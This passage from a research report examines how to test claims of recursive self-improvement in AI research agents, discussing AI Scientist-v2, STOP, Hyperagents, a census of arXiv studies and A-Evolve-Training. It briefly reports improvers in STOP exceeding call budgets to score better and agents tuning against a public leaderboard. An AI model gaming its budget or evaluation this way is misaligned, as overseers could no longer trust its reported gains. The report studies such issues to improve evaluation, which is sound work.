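The first loop looks the least autonomous on three of the four measures, even though a simple script could probably replace the engineer. The second looks almost fully autonomous, but accuracy falls from 46% to 41% when the laboratory removes the suggested design from the final program.

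The best-of-ten loop scores low on every measure, but its result overstates what a typical run gains. If the true gains vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten will be about three points above the average, and a typical run would gain only about three points. The summary also needs to state how many runs the laboratory made and how it chose the one it reported.

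The share of decisions is the easiest of these measures to manipulate, because an agent makes thousands of small choices and counting them all would push the human share towards zero. Human hours are harder to distort but don't measure how important the human contribution was. Tracing the origin of key ideas comes closest to what most readers want to know, though it requires extra runs and can be inconclusive when two ideas work only together. Laboratories already use different measures. OpenAI reports how often people intervene in its agents' tasks, while Anthropic grades its model's work by level of autonomy.

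### The AI Scientist-v2 and its workshop paper

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with academic partners, is a system of language-model agents that proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 its second version, AI Scientist-v2, produced a paper that scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gave the first account of how that paper was made. *Nature* published a later account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The fullest counts are in the supplement to another version of that article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which lists the authors in a different order.

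The workshop invited papers on the limitations of deep learning, including negative results. The team gave the system this theme to generate ideas, then changed the prompt to get ideas for applied fields such as agriculture and public health. Because real-world data often needs manual preparation, they also picked several datasets themselves, including one on detecting pests.

The team next chose three ideas, and the system ran each one several times. The team discarded experiments with faulty code or a design that did not match the hypothesis, then selected one finished manuscript for each idea.

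| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Manuscripts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25, shared | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| Label noise calibration | The same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | One of three |

The successful paper reported that a method meant to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways did not work. Its three reviewers, who knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, scored it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but the team had agreed before submission to withdraw it, and did so.

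This was a real achievement, but the standard for acceptance was fairly low. The workshop accepted 70% of the 43 papers it reviewed, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of its three papers was good enough to be accepted there. One success in three attempts is also weak evidence of reliability. A system whose papers each had a 25% chance of acceptance would get at least one of three accepted 58% of the time.

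Yamada and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, once people had set the topic, the work proceeded "without any human intervention or editing". Nobody edited the code, figures or text of the submitted papers, but people chose which ideas to pursue and which manuscripts to submit, and this changed what was reported. Yamada and colleagues call these choices "meta-selection" and compare them to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review.

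The accounts differ on what that selection involved. The 2025 paper gives about twenty applied ideas, while the later supplement gives 136. The 2025 paper says the team picked the final manuscripts for coherence and scientific quality, but Lu and colleagues list only fit with the topic, working code that matched the idea, and correct formatting. This difference matters because choosing the best science is a larger human contribution than rejecting papers with broken figures. A log kept at the time would have recorded both the number of ideas and the selection criteria.

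Lu and colleagues argue that, without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same papers, but also others, at a greater total cost. The counts give a rough idea of the extra work. If all 161 ideas had received as many attempts as the chosen three did on average, the system would have run about 1,600 experiments and written about 2,000 manuscripts. A person or program would still have had to find the three worth sending to a workshop that reviewed 43 papers.

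The people who selected the successful paper had not made sure that its experiment was sound. When the team examined the code behind it, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data.

Since the *Nature* article appeared in March 2026, public descriptions have mostly omitted that people selected the ideas and manuscripts. The article mentions manual filtering at each stage. UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), a release from one of the universities involved, says the system does research "all without the assistance of humans". Sakana AI calls a paper by the system the first fully AI-generated one to pass rigorous human peer review, and Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) uses similar words. An accurate disclosure would need only two more sentences: "People set the theme, redirected the prompt, chose some of the data, and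 picked 3 of 161 ideas and 3 of 37 manuscripts. They did not edit the submitted papers."

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026), from another group, makes a much more modest claim about a comparable result. It reports that an artificial life conference accepted a paper made with its system, after people had thoroughly verified and edited the manuscript. It describes the paper as the work of human researchers who used the system as a tool.

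### Testing how much a loop depends on people

A log records what people did, but not what would have happened without them. To find that out, researchers need to rerun the loop with one kind of human input removed and audit the results.

To test the value of seed ideas, a laboratory could run the same loop several times with them and several times without. The AI Scientist has two modes that come close to this comparison. In one, people supply a working program and one or two simple ideas, and in the other, the system writes its first program itself. But the second mode also searches through many versions of an experiment in parallel, so a difference between the modes would not show how much the human program and ideas contributed. A laboratory could isolate the effect of the seed ideas by removing only those from the first mode.

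Forbidding human repairs shows how often a system gets stuck. Starting from a human-written program, the AI Scientist tried to fix its own errors on three research topics. Yamada and colleagues report how many papers it completed with each of four language models.

| Model | Ideas | Completed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 81 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 66 |
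| GPT-4o | 154 | 43 |

Formatting edits may determine whether there is a paper to submit, even if they add nothing to the science. GPT-4o wrote the second-best papers but often failed to produce valid LaTeX, the typesetting code for scientific papers. A person who fixed only the formatting could have rescued many of them. Undark (2026) reports that three of four conference submissions by Carl, an AI research system from the Autoscience Institute, passed review, with varying levels of human input. *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically* (Buntz, 2025) reports that, according to the company, people made only minor edits to citations and formatting in a later full-length workshop paper.

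Having a second team run a system can show whether it relies on its builders' unwritten knowledge. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) ran AI Scientist-v2's idea generator with GLM-5.2 instead of the original language model and obtained 153 of the 200 ideas requested. The shortfall might come from the new model or from a problem the original team would have known how to fix. Having the second team also run the generator with the original model would separate these explanations, and a fuller test would run the whole system through to finished papers.

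Researchers could also test the value of human selection by sending reviewers some manuscripts that people picked and others drawn at random from the same pool, without telling them how each was chosen. If reviewers found a third of the picked papers and a tenth of the random ones good enough, the test would need about 50 papers in each group to detect the difference reliably. The 37 manuscripts from the workshop experiment would be too few.

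A program could also select the papers. The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer that predicted accept-or-reject decisions on 2025 conference papers with 66% accuracy, giving accepted and rejected papers equal weight. In an earlier experiment, human committees matched each other's decisions equally well. The automated reviewer rejected all three workshop submissions under its usual conference standard. After the team adjusted it for workshops, it passed only the one that the human reviewers had favoured. Three papers are too few to show that it could replace the team. It also reads only the finished manuscript, whereas the team checked whether the code tested the stated idea.

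### How much of the result belongs to people?

On one view, goals and scaffolds are ordinary research inputs. A doctoral student uses other people's software, works on a supervisor's topic and spends a funder's money, and the thesis is still the student's. Yamada and colleagues similarly compare choosing ideas to deciding which experiments to fund. On this view, the important fact about the workshop paper is that the system did everything between the idea and the finished text. The human effort per result also falls each time someone reuses a scaffold.

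The opposing view is that choosing what to pursue is a large part of research. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026) argues that ideas chosen by AI agents rarely hold up once someone carries them out, and that human steering should be an integral part of the research system. The system in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) tried about ten ideas for each starting paper to find one that worked, and the report cites another project in which only 21 of about 5,000 ideas led to genuine innovations. When successes are this rare, a person who can recognise a promising idea saves a great deal of computing and may make the result possible. The professor comparison also supports this view, since a professor who sets the topic and picks the work to submit is often one of the authors.

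In a process meant to improve itself without people, the most important distinction is whether human work has to be repeated for every result. A scaffold that people build once and then leave alone does not limit how long the process can run, so it seems reasonable to treat it as an ordinary input. But it becomes recurring work if people have to rebuild it whenever the underlying model changes. If people must choose the ideas, repair the experiments or select the output every time, the process can go no faster than they can. The workshop experiment needed new human choices for each of its three papers.

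## How could one show that the improvement process itself has become better?

Even a loop that needs no recurring human work is limited by how good its improver is. Recursive self-improvement depends on the improver itself getting better. This is harder to test than a gain in the final system because a run changes both at once.

### Why a single run cannot show it

In the training-program example, a run tests the agent's original instructions only on early programs, and the instructions the agent wrote at round 15 only on later ones. Likewise, the two improvers in the two-state example from Chen and colleagues are each tested on only one system. The early improver gains 0.1 from system A and the later one gains 0.8 from system B, but the difference in gains comes entirely from the systems.

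The table compares this explanation with two invented ones that fit the same run.

| Explanation | Early improver on A (seen) | Later improver on A (not seen) | Early improver on B (not seen) | Later improver on B (seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the system matters | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the improver matters | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The later improver is worse | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

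The explanations differ only in what they predict for the pairings that never occurred. Comparing rounds with equal scores would not help, because A and B have the same score.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let g(s, I) be the expected audited gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. Here s means everything the loop has retained apart from the improver. A later improver I′ is better than an earlier improver I at s if g(s, I′) > g(s, I). Let K(· | s, I) be the probability distribution of the outcome of a round, meaning the next system and the audited gain. The result rests on three assumptions:

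- It is possible to combine any improver with any system.
- The system, together with any relevant history, fully determines the improver, so I = φ(s) for some function φ.
- The laboratory knows nothing else about K.

Every round of every run is then a draw from K(· | s, φ(s)). Now define another distribution,

K̃(· | s, I) = K(· | s, φ(s)) for every I,

under which the choice of improver makes no difference. K̃ predicts exactly the same data as K. So no number of runs, from any starting systems, can reveal g(s, I′) − g(s, φ(s)) for an improver I′ other than φ(s).

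Real loops satisfy the second assumption only roughly. If random edits led two runs to the same training program but different instructions, a fair comparison would be possible. This may rarely happen in a loop that changes its improver only through its own retained edits, but a laboratory can set it up deliberately.

### How to run a same-start comparison

In the running example, a same-start comparison would test, on the same programs, the agent's original instructions and the ones it wrote at round 15.

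1. Save both sets of instructions, and use them with the same version of the agent's model and the same tools.
2. Choose the starting programs in advance, and give each improver an identical copy.
3. Give every run the same budget, such as 30 rounds and $413 for chips and tokens.
4. Repeat each pairing of improver and starting program with new random seeds.
5. Audit the last promoted program from every run on the withheld test, without telling the grader which improver produced it.
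6. Report the average difference in gain for each starting program, with a confidence interval, and list every run, including those that failed.

Identical copies matter because the later agent can carry over knowledge from the earlier run. If it keeps its notes from 15 rounds of work, it may repeat the edits that worked. Chen and colleagues did not count one comparison from a system called SwarmRSI as same-start because the research notes it passed on contained parts of solutions. The laboratory should therefore give both agents the same notes or none.

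Instructions can also contain such knowledge, so the laboratory should include starting programs that neither improver has seen. These invented results show why.

| Starting program | Gain with original instructions | Gain with rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The original program | 6.0 points | 8.0 points |
| The program from round 15 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Average of three new programs | 5.0 points | 5.2 points |

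The rewritten instructions help with the program the agent had already worked on but hardly at all with new ones. The agent probably learned more about that program than about how to improve programs in general. The laboratory therefore has to state in advance whether its claim is about one starting program or an average over a wider set.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the gains vary between runs. If the gains have a standard deviation of two points, the laboratory needs about 16 runs of each improver from a given start to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. A one-point difference would take about 63 runs of each. With three runs of each, the laboratory would have the same chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 4.6 points or more.

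At the prices used earlier, 32 runs would cost about $13,200 for the search and $1,100 for the final test. Scoring all 32 programs on the same withheld test does not reintroduce the selection problem, because the result is the average of their scores rather than the best one.

### What same-start experiments have found

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Their improver was a short program that asked a language model for better versions of some code and returned the highest-scoring one. They applied it to its own code for several rounds, then measured how well each resulting improver could improve the same simple solution to a puzzle. In the puzzle, a program has to learn a hidden rule for labelling strings of bits from examples that include some wrong labels.

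Across five runs with GPT-4, the average score on new instances of the puzzle rose after one to three rounds of self-improvement. It fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced an improvement of at least 3%. One reason was that GPT-3.5 proposed changes, such as randomly replacing text, that did little harm to a short puzzle solution but broke the improver's longer code.

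Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of the better GPT-4 improvers on five new tasks. It beat the original improver on all five, by 1.5 to 54 points, so its gains were not limited to one task. But they chose it because it performed well, and a typical run might have produced a less useful improver.

They note that an improver that is better at such tasks need not be better at improving itself. A direct test of recursion would use improvers as the starting systems and measure how well their successors improve other code. STOP also shows why software outside the improver's control should enforce the budget. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce limits on model calls, improvers that ignored them scored better, so the loop favoured those improvers.

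In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate loop that can create training data, edit a model's scaffold or train its weights. A scheduling agent decides what to do next. After each complete run with a fixed budget, called a "term", another agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions. According to Chen and colleagues, the original improver worked on one copy of a released system and the updated improver on another. With equal budgets and sealed test data, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2.

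This is good evidence that the updated improver was better for that system. Tan and colleagues report averages over five random seeds. With five runs of each improver, a lead of 2.3 points would be about two standard errors if the gains had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. However, the agent that rewrote the instructions had read the full record of the preceding term, so the update may include lessons specific to that system. Testing both improvers on an unfamiliar system would show how much of the lead was general.

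The result in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* was less clear. In the original AIDE² run, a research agent that people had developed over two years rewrote the code of a simpler one. The paper tested whether the best agent found in the first 50 steps could do the rewriting better than the human-engineered agent. Both worked on identical copies of the discovered agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grade was 0.780 when the discovered agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the human-engineered agent did.

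The paper calls this inconclusive, and three runs of each are too few to rule out a useful difference in either direction. The discovered agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-engineered one after about 40, so the discovered agent may be faster. Both averages were also close to the 0.778 that the original run reached after 99 proposals, which suggests that the tasks left little room for a better improver to stand out. The grades came from the tasks used to choose between agents, so luck in selection may have raised both averages. Still, the discovered agent was not obviously worse than a strong human-engineered one, which is a harder standard to meet than beating a simple early version.

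### What audited reruns add

Repeated runs of one later improver can show that it is better than the original, but not that the loop tends to produce better improvers. In the running example, the agent may have written unusually good instructions by luck. To find out, the laboratory has to rerun the whole loop from the beginning several times, audit each result, and compare each new later improver with the original.

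If the laboratory can do only 16 runs with later improvers, it would learn more about the loop from four runs with each of four improvers from separate reruns than from 16 runs with one. Scoring one final system many times measures only the noise in the scoring, so it cannot replace these runs.

A few successful reruns don't establish a high success rate. If all five reruns produce a better improver, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is at least 55%. With three successes in three reruns, that lower bound is 37%.

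The main run of AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, and two further complete runs accepted two and four. Each run therefore found improvements, as measured by the loop's own selection grade. The main tests on outside benchmarks used agents from only one run, so they do not show how consistently the loop produces agents that do well on other tasks.

### Evolving and frozen improvers

Many developers run the improvement loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver frozen. Comparing the runs shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a whole run. It doesn't show whether the later improver is better than the original on the same system, because the two improvers are soon working on different systems.

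The two questions can have different answers. An early change to the agent's instructions might lead the evolving run to a training program that is easy to improve, and the run could then finish ahead even if its final instructions are no better than the originals. Or the rewritten instructions might be much better, but the run might spend so much of its budget writing and testing them that it finishes no higher. A developer deciding whether to allow self-modification needs the frozen comparison, while one choosing an improver for the next project needs the same-start comparison.

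*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that edit their own code. The loop keeps these agents in a growing archive and picks the next one to modify from it. The paper treats better coding scores as a sign that agents have become better at improving themselves, because editing an agent is a coding task. This is plausible, but fixing a stated fault in a program is different from deciding what an agent should change about itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed, handwritten step makes that decision in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

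Chen and colleagues describe a control for the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the improver stays fixed. A better result from the full loop would show that self-modification helped over the run, but not that a late agent could improve a given agent more than the first one could, because each loop builds its own archive. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the later Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with clade-level metaproductivity, which Chen and colleagues explain as the performance of an agent's descendants. This measure reflects an agent's skill as an improver better than the agent's own score does, but it also depends on the agent's quality as a starting point.

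Hyperagents extend the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the improver part of the code that the system can edit. Zhang and colleagues ran the system five times with an editable improver and five times with a frozen one. On predicting whether conferences had accepted papers, the median test score was 0.710 with the editable improver and 0.0 with the frozen one. On designing rewards to train a simulated robot, the scores were 0.372 and 0.213, respectively.

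The zero for paper review exaggerates the difference in ability. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the early improvement came from learning how to submit an answer. Still, the evolving loop overcame the formatting problem more reliably than the frozen one.

Zhang and colleagues then used agents from these runs on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each agent has an improver and a part that does the task, and the researchers tested the two separately. They kept the improver fixed for 50 rounds in every case.

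| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Chen and colleagues had not counted the *Hyperagents* transfer experiment as a same-start comparison because it moved the improver and the task-solving part together. The November 2026 revision of *Hyperagents* answers that objection with separate tests. Its comparison of "improver only" with "nothing" is effectively same-start, because both conditions began with the original task-solving part. This comparison is strong evidence that the improver got better, especially because the improvers came from five separate runs and had not been developed on the new task.

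The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The initial agent again scored zero because of its answer format. The original improver, when allowed to rewrite itself for 200 rounds, reached 0.610 without any transfer, so most agents may reach about 0.6 once they overcome the early obstacles. The transferred improvers may mainly have been better at overcoming them. The comparison also matched the number of rounds, but the amount of compute may have differed.

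A loop can achieve large gains on its tasks without producing an improver that helps on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand to paper review and robot rewards, where it scored 0.590 and 0.348. When they transferred its agents to mathematics grading, the median gain was zero. A system's results may also come without any change to its improver. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can modify its own improver, but reports that the agent's discoveries so far came from the unmodified improver.

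### What would show compounding

Improvement compounds only if each new improver beats the previous one by a larger margin than in the preceding comparison, with both improvers given the same starting point each time. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, Ishibashi and colleagues ran part of this test by applying versions from three iterations of their loop to the same initial model, but they did not state that the versions had equal budgets.

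Measuring growth in the lead between generations takes many more runs than measuring a single improver gain. Suppose the second generation leads the first by one point and the third leads the second by two. If gains have a standard deviation of two points, the laboratory would need about 190 runs of each generation for an 80% chance of detecting that the lead had grown. That is three times as many runs per improver as an ordinary one-point difference requires, because the difference between two leads depends on three averages.

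Equal gains in percentage points may not be equal improvements, since raising accuracy from 40% to 42% may be much easier than raising it from 90% to 92%. A laboratory could instead measure the cost for each generation to reach a fixed score. If three successive generations cost $400, $200 and $50, the first step would halve the cost and the second would cut it by three-quarters. The laboratory should also report the cost of producing each generation, because compounding would matter less in practice if every new improver cost ten times as much to find as the last.

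Over five terms, Tan and colleagues' loop gained 26.2 points with updates to the scheduler and 20.7 without them, and the gap widened every term. This alone does not show compounding, because a constant advantage of one point per term would also widen the gap. The gain per term fell in both versions, dropping to 1.5 points or less by the fourth term without updates and by the fifth with them. The falling gains don't rule out that the improvement process got better, since the system may have been approaching the limit of what the method could achieve.

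Zhang and colleagues looked for continued improvement by starting 200-round runs with agents from their earlier experiments. These runs had a median final score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that started with the original agent, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that improvements could accumulate across runs, but accept that their results do not establish self-accelerating progress. Even a clear lead would have shown only that the earlier work was useful, because the test did not measure whether the gains from successive improvers were growing.

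### Is the test too expensive at the frontier?

Nobody can repeat a frontier training project dozens of times. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* says that a decisive test would be prohibitively costly even for AIDE², which rewrites agent code and trains no frontier model. Such a test would need more runs and a full evaluation of every final agent on outside benchmarks. The six runs already performed contained about three times as many steps as the original eight-day run.

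A laboratory can use less compute by testing the improvers on smaller projects. If each of 32 runs used 1% of a frontier project's compute, the comparison would add 32% to the compute the project needs. But which improver is better may depend on the project's scale. STOP's method helped with GPT-4 but did harm with GPT-3.5, so a laboratory that had tried only the weaker model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the stronger one. Even with tests at several sizes, the laboratory would still have to extrapolate to the frontier.

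Shorter runs save money too, but they favour improvers that make early gains. In the AIDE² test, the discovered agent would probably have been ahead if the runs had stopped after 20 steps, but after 50 steps the two were almost level. A short test would therefore support a claim about speed but not about the final result.

Large laboratories may get some of the evidence from their ordinary work. If a laboratory gives its agents 2,000 similar research jobs a month, it could randomly assign 100 of them to last year's agent and the rest to the current one. The main drawback would be slower or poorer work on those 100 jobs. Random assignment would make the starting projects comparable on average, provided both agents had the same tools and compute. The design would not capture an improver's effect over a long project, where each decision changes what is possible later.

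When even these tests cost too much, the laboratory can make a narrower claim. It might say that its new agent finds better training settings for models with up to a billion parameters, or only that the final model is better than the previous one. Either claim could be valuable and well supported, but neither would show whether the next round of frontier research will yield more than the last, which is the part of the recursive claim that matters most for forecasts of accelerating progress. A rising product score isn't evidence of a better improver, even when a same-start comparison is too expensive to run.

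## What do published studies of self-improving systems report and leave out?

Most published studies of self-improving systems test whether the final system is better, but far fewer run the tests needed to support a claim about the improvement process. Chen and colleagues measured this difference in a census of papers on arXiv, the public archive where much machine-learning research first appears.

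A search of titles and abstracts on 17 October 2026 for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants found 173 records. After surveys, position papers, pure theory and benchmarks without a self-improving system of their own were removed, 114 studies remained. Studies whose loop had failed were included if the researchers had run the loop and described the outcome. In 90 of the 114, the researchers call their own loop or system recursively self-improving. In the other 24, they mention the idea only as motivation.

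### What the studies report

The table gives the main results for the 90 studies. The other two columns show checks on those results, one using a random sample of the 114 studies that people coded by hand and the other using 20 well-known works that Hao Wu and colleagues picked as representative in their survey.

| What the study reports | 90 studies | Human-checked sample of 29 | 20 established works |
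|---|---|---|---|
| A test beyond the development tasks, on a broad reading | 90% | 83% | 95% |
| A test on tasks used for no selection | 60% | 41% | 45% |
| A comparison with a simpler method at a matched budget | 37% | 34% | 20% |
| Two or more audited reruns of the whole loop | 22% | 14% | 25% |
| A null control | 19% | 28% | 20% |
| A same-start comparison at a matched budget, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 | – | 1 of 8 |

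The figures count what papers describe, so a team may have run a control that its paper doesn't report. For example, a team that ran its loop five times but wrote about one run is grouped with teams that ran it once. The census shows how often readers can check whether a loop improved a system. Chen and colleagues state that it does not establish that current loops fail to do so.

Of the 81 studies behind the 90% in the first row, 27 do not meet the stricter standard in the second. Fourteen of these also used their test tasks for some selection, such as choosing a checkpoint. Five kept only part of their headline result separate from development. The other eight do not explain how the test tasks relate to the loop, so nobody outside those teams can tell whether they used the tasks correctly.

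The studies provide less evidence about the self-improvement loop itself. Of the 90 studies, 66 report a single run or do not give the number of runs. In 45, the researchers claim that gains accumulate over rounds, but 14 of those studies report neither an audit across rounds nor audited reruns. Only six of the 90 combine an audit across rounds, audited reruns and a comparison at a matched budget.

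These omissions matter because development scores and outside tests often give different results when a paper reports both. Of the 90 studies, 64 report no audit to compare with the development scores. Of the other 26, 22 report a gain that carried over only partly or not at all. In one of these, ECG-RSI, a loop trains a model to read heart traces. The model's error rate on the feedback set fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds, but the gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third. Three of the seven benchmarks got worse in the last round.

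The rate of 22 in 26 can't be generalized to all self-improvement loops. Researchers have more reason to report both scores when the difference is interesting, and some of the 22 cases concern a baseline or a discarded variant instead of the main method. But the cases are common enough that a development score alone deserves little trust.

### Claims of a better improver

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report a comparison. The new process does better in 22 of those, but there is a problem with what the studies compared.

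| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers from the same start, at a matched budget | 4 |
| The same, without a stated matched budget | 3 |
| An evolving improver and a frozen one over a whole run | 7 |
| Something else, such as a frozen evaluator or a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The four studies in the first row are STOP, Tan and colleagues' MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS. STOP's result depended on the language model. In Sivia, the original and learned versions of an updater each revised the same skill. MASS compared how well a model designed workflows before and after one generation of self-improvement. That comparison of improvers is sound, but it leaves other questions about the study open. The same model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and although model judges' ratings rose, scores on two benchmarks with executable tests fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from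 62.6 to 61.1.

A record of 22 wins in 23 may mean that later improvers are better. It may also mean that researchers tend not to publish comparisons they lose. The AIDE² team ran a same-start comparison and reported no clear difference, but AIDE² is not among the 26 because the team did not claim a better improver.

### How far to trust the figures

People individually reviewed the codes only for the sample and the improver comparisons. The AI assistant that assigned the other codes tended to credit studies too readily with keeping their test tasks separate.

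Some items were also hard for anyone to code. Before resolving their differences, the assistant and the human coder agreed on audited reruns in 97% of the sampled studies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For tests on tasks not used for any selection, they agreed in 67% of studies, with a kappa of 0.36. Kappa was 0.25 for matched budgets and 0.33 for null controls. It was lowest, at 0.12, for whether a paper's framing goes beyond what the researchers tested. The census finds such a gap in 30% of the 90 studies, but in 55% of those that people checked, so neither figure is very reliable.

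Humans checked a sample of 22 of the 90 studies. In this sample, 45% of studies have a strict test, compared with 60% of all 90, and 14% have audited reruns, compared with 22% of all 90. The two shares are lower in the sample for different reasons.

Strict tests appear in 10 of the 22 studies in the human-checked group (45%) and in 44 of the other 68 (65%). Chance could produce part of this difference, but the assistant's known tendency to code generously probably accounts for some of it. Chen and colleagues tightened their rules after the first pass and recoded the studies. On the sample, the new codes exactly matched the human-checked figure of 41% of all 29 studies. But they wrote the new rules after studying the disagreements on those same papers, so the match is closer to a score on development data than to an independent check. I estimate that the true share is nearer to half than to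 60%.

The census figure for audited reruns is probably about right, since the difference between 14% and 22% is two studies out of 22 and the coders hardly disagreed. The figure for null controls may be too low, because the assistant initially found them in 7% of the sample, compared with 28% in the final codes.

A second person, who had not seen the existing codes, coded all the comparisons between improvers. The two codings agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases and on whether it fully qualified in 72%. Half of the 16 disagreements were only about whether a paper had stated that budgets were equal. A more lenient reader could add the three comparisons that had the same start but no stated budget, and SwarmRSI, which Chen and colleagues excluded because it passed parts of solutions along. That would bring the qualifying comparisons to 8 of 26, still less than a third.

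The main contrast still holds. Of the 29 human-checked studies, ten have a strict test of the product but no audited reruns, and only two have audited reruns but no strict test of the product.

### What a search by phrase misses

The search only found papers that use a particular label, so it could not find teams that built the same kind of loop under another name or laboratories that published nothing. It found only two of the 20 established works, STOP and a system called Metaⁿ. The 18 it missed include the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving algorithms.

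Use of the label also grew quickly, with 106 of the 173 records appearing on or after 1 September 2026, less than seven weeks before the search. The census therefore describes recent preprints more than a settled field, and researchers may add controls to some of them in revision. Of the studies posted since 1 September, 66% have a strict test and 25% have audited reruns, compared with 46% and 15% of the earlier ones. With so few studies in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

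The 20 established works have much the same gaps, which suggests that the gaps are not peculiar to hurried papers with a popular phrase in the title. Nineteen of the 20 test beyond the development tasks, nine have a strict test, and five have audited reruns. Of the eight that claim a better improver, seven report some comparison at a matched budget, but only STOP's is a same-start comparison. The later revision of *Hyperagents* could arguably count as a second, because it tests the improver separately. Wu and colleagues chose these works to illustrate different ways of updating a system, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common each practice is outside the search.

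### A-Evolve-Training

The census summarizes each study in a row of codes, which can hide details. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first public case of AI agents post-training a 30-billion-parameter model on their own. The agents' model scored 0.86 on the public leaderboard of a contest in which the best human entry scored 0.87. On 1 June 2026, the agents' model ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries.

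NVIDIA ran the contest on Kaggle. Entrants all started from the same open model, Nemotron 3 Nano, and tried to make it better at logic puzzles that require finding a hidden rule and applying it. According to NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, they could submit only a small LoRA adapter, a set of extra weights added to the original model. This is post-training, but it is narrower than the "end-to-end post-training of a frontier-class model" that Shi and colleagues set as their standard.

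Each of the four rounds worked like this:

1. Eight agents each received a copy of the same workspace, which people had built and checked. It held the base model, a program for making training data, and the code for training and evaluation.
2. One agent kept the baseline recipe, to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data, then trained a model and scored it on a development set.
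3. Another agent summarised the eight results and fetched the contest's public leaderboard.
4. A "meta agent" rewrote the search policy, which told the next round's agents what to explore, what to avoid and which settings to start from.

The workspace never changed, and the agents in each round had no memory of the previous one, so only the search policy could carry lessons from one round to the next. The meta agent could not edit its own standing rules, which included treating the leaderboard as authoritative.

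| Round | Best-known approach | Development score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human-built workspace | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Better basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Several improvements combined | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | More training aimed at the weakest puzzles | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | A rebalanced mix of puzzles | 0.89 | 0.86 |

### What the 0.86 is worth

Shi and colleagues call 0.86 a "held-out" score. The agents never saw the leaderboard's answers, but they checked its scores in every round and used them to decide what to try next, so 0.86 is a selection score. How much it overstates the system's performance depends partly on how many models the team submitted, which Shi and colleagues do not report.

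The scores were also noisy. NVIDIA warns that scores can move by a few points between repeated submissions, and mentions a team that was second on the public leaderboard and sixth on the private one. The one-point difference between 0.86 and 0.87 is therefore little evidence that either result is better. The human score also probably benefited from luck, because it was the highest of about 4,000 entries. A-EVO Lab's project page, *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, describes the result as approximate "human parity", but the paper avoids claiming a match with human researchers.

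The rise from 0.80 to 0.86 is harder to attribute to chance. If all 32 models from the four rounds were equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score would be about three points above the average, which is half the reported gain. The loop probably produced a better model than the one people gave it, but how much better is uncertain.

NVIDIA decided the final ranking with a better test, a private leaderboard whose scores entrants could not see during the contest. Shi and colleagues report only the public standing, and NVIDIA named the top three teams in its account of the contest but did not mention their system. If the team kept its entry in until the end, Kaggle should hold a private score for it. Publishing that score would take little effort and would give readers better evidence than the 0.86.

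### The metric that stopped working

Shi and colleagues consider the third round their most important result. The agents had found that the model was weak on equation puzzles, and they used new training to raise its development score on these from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82. The overall development score rose by nine points, while the leaderboard score rose by one point.

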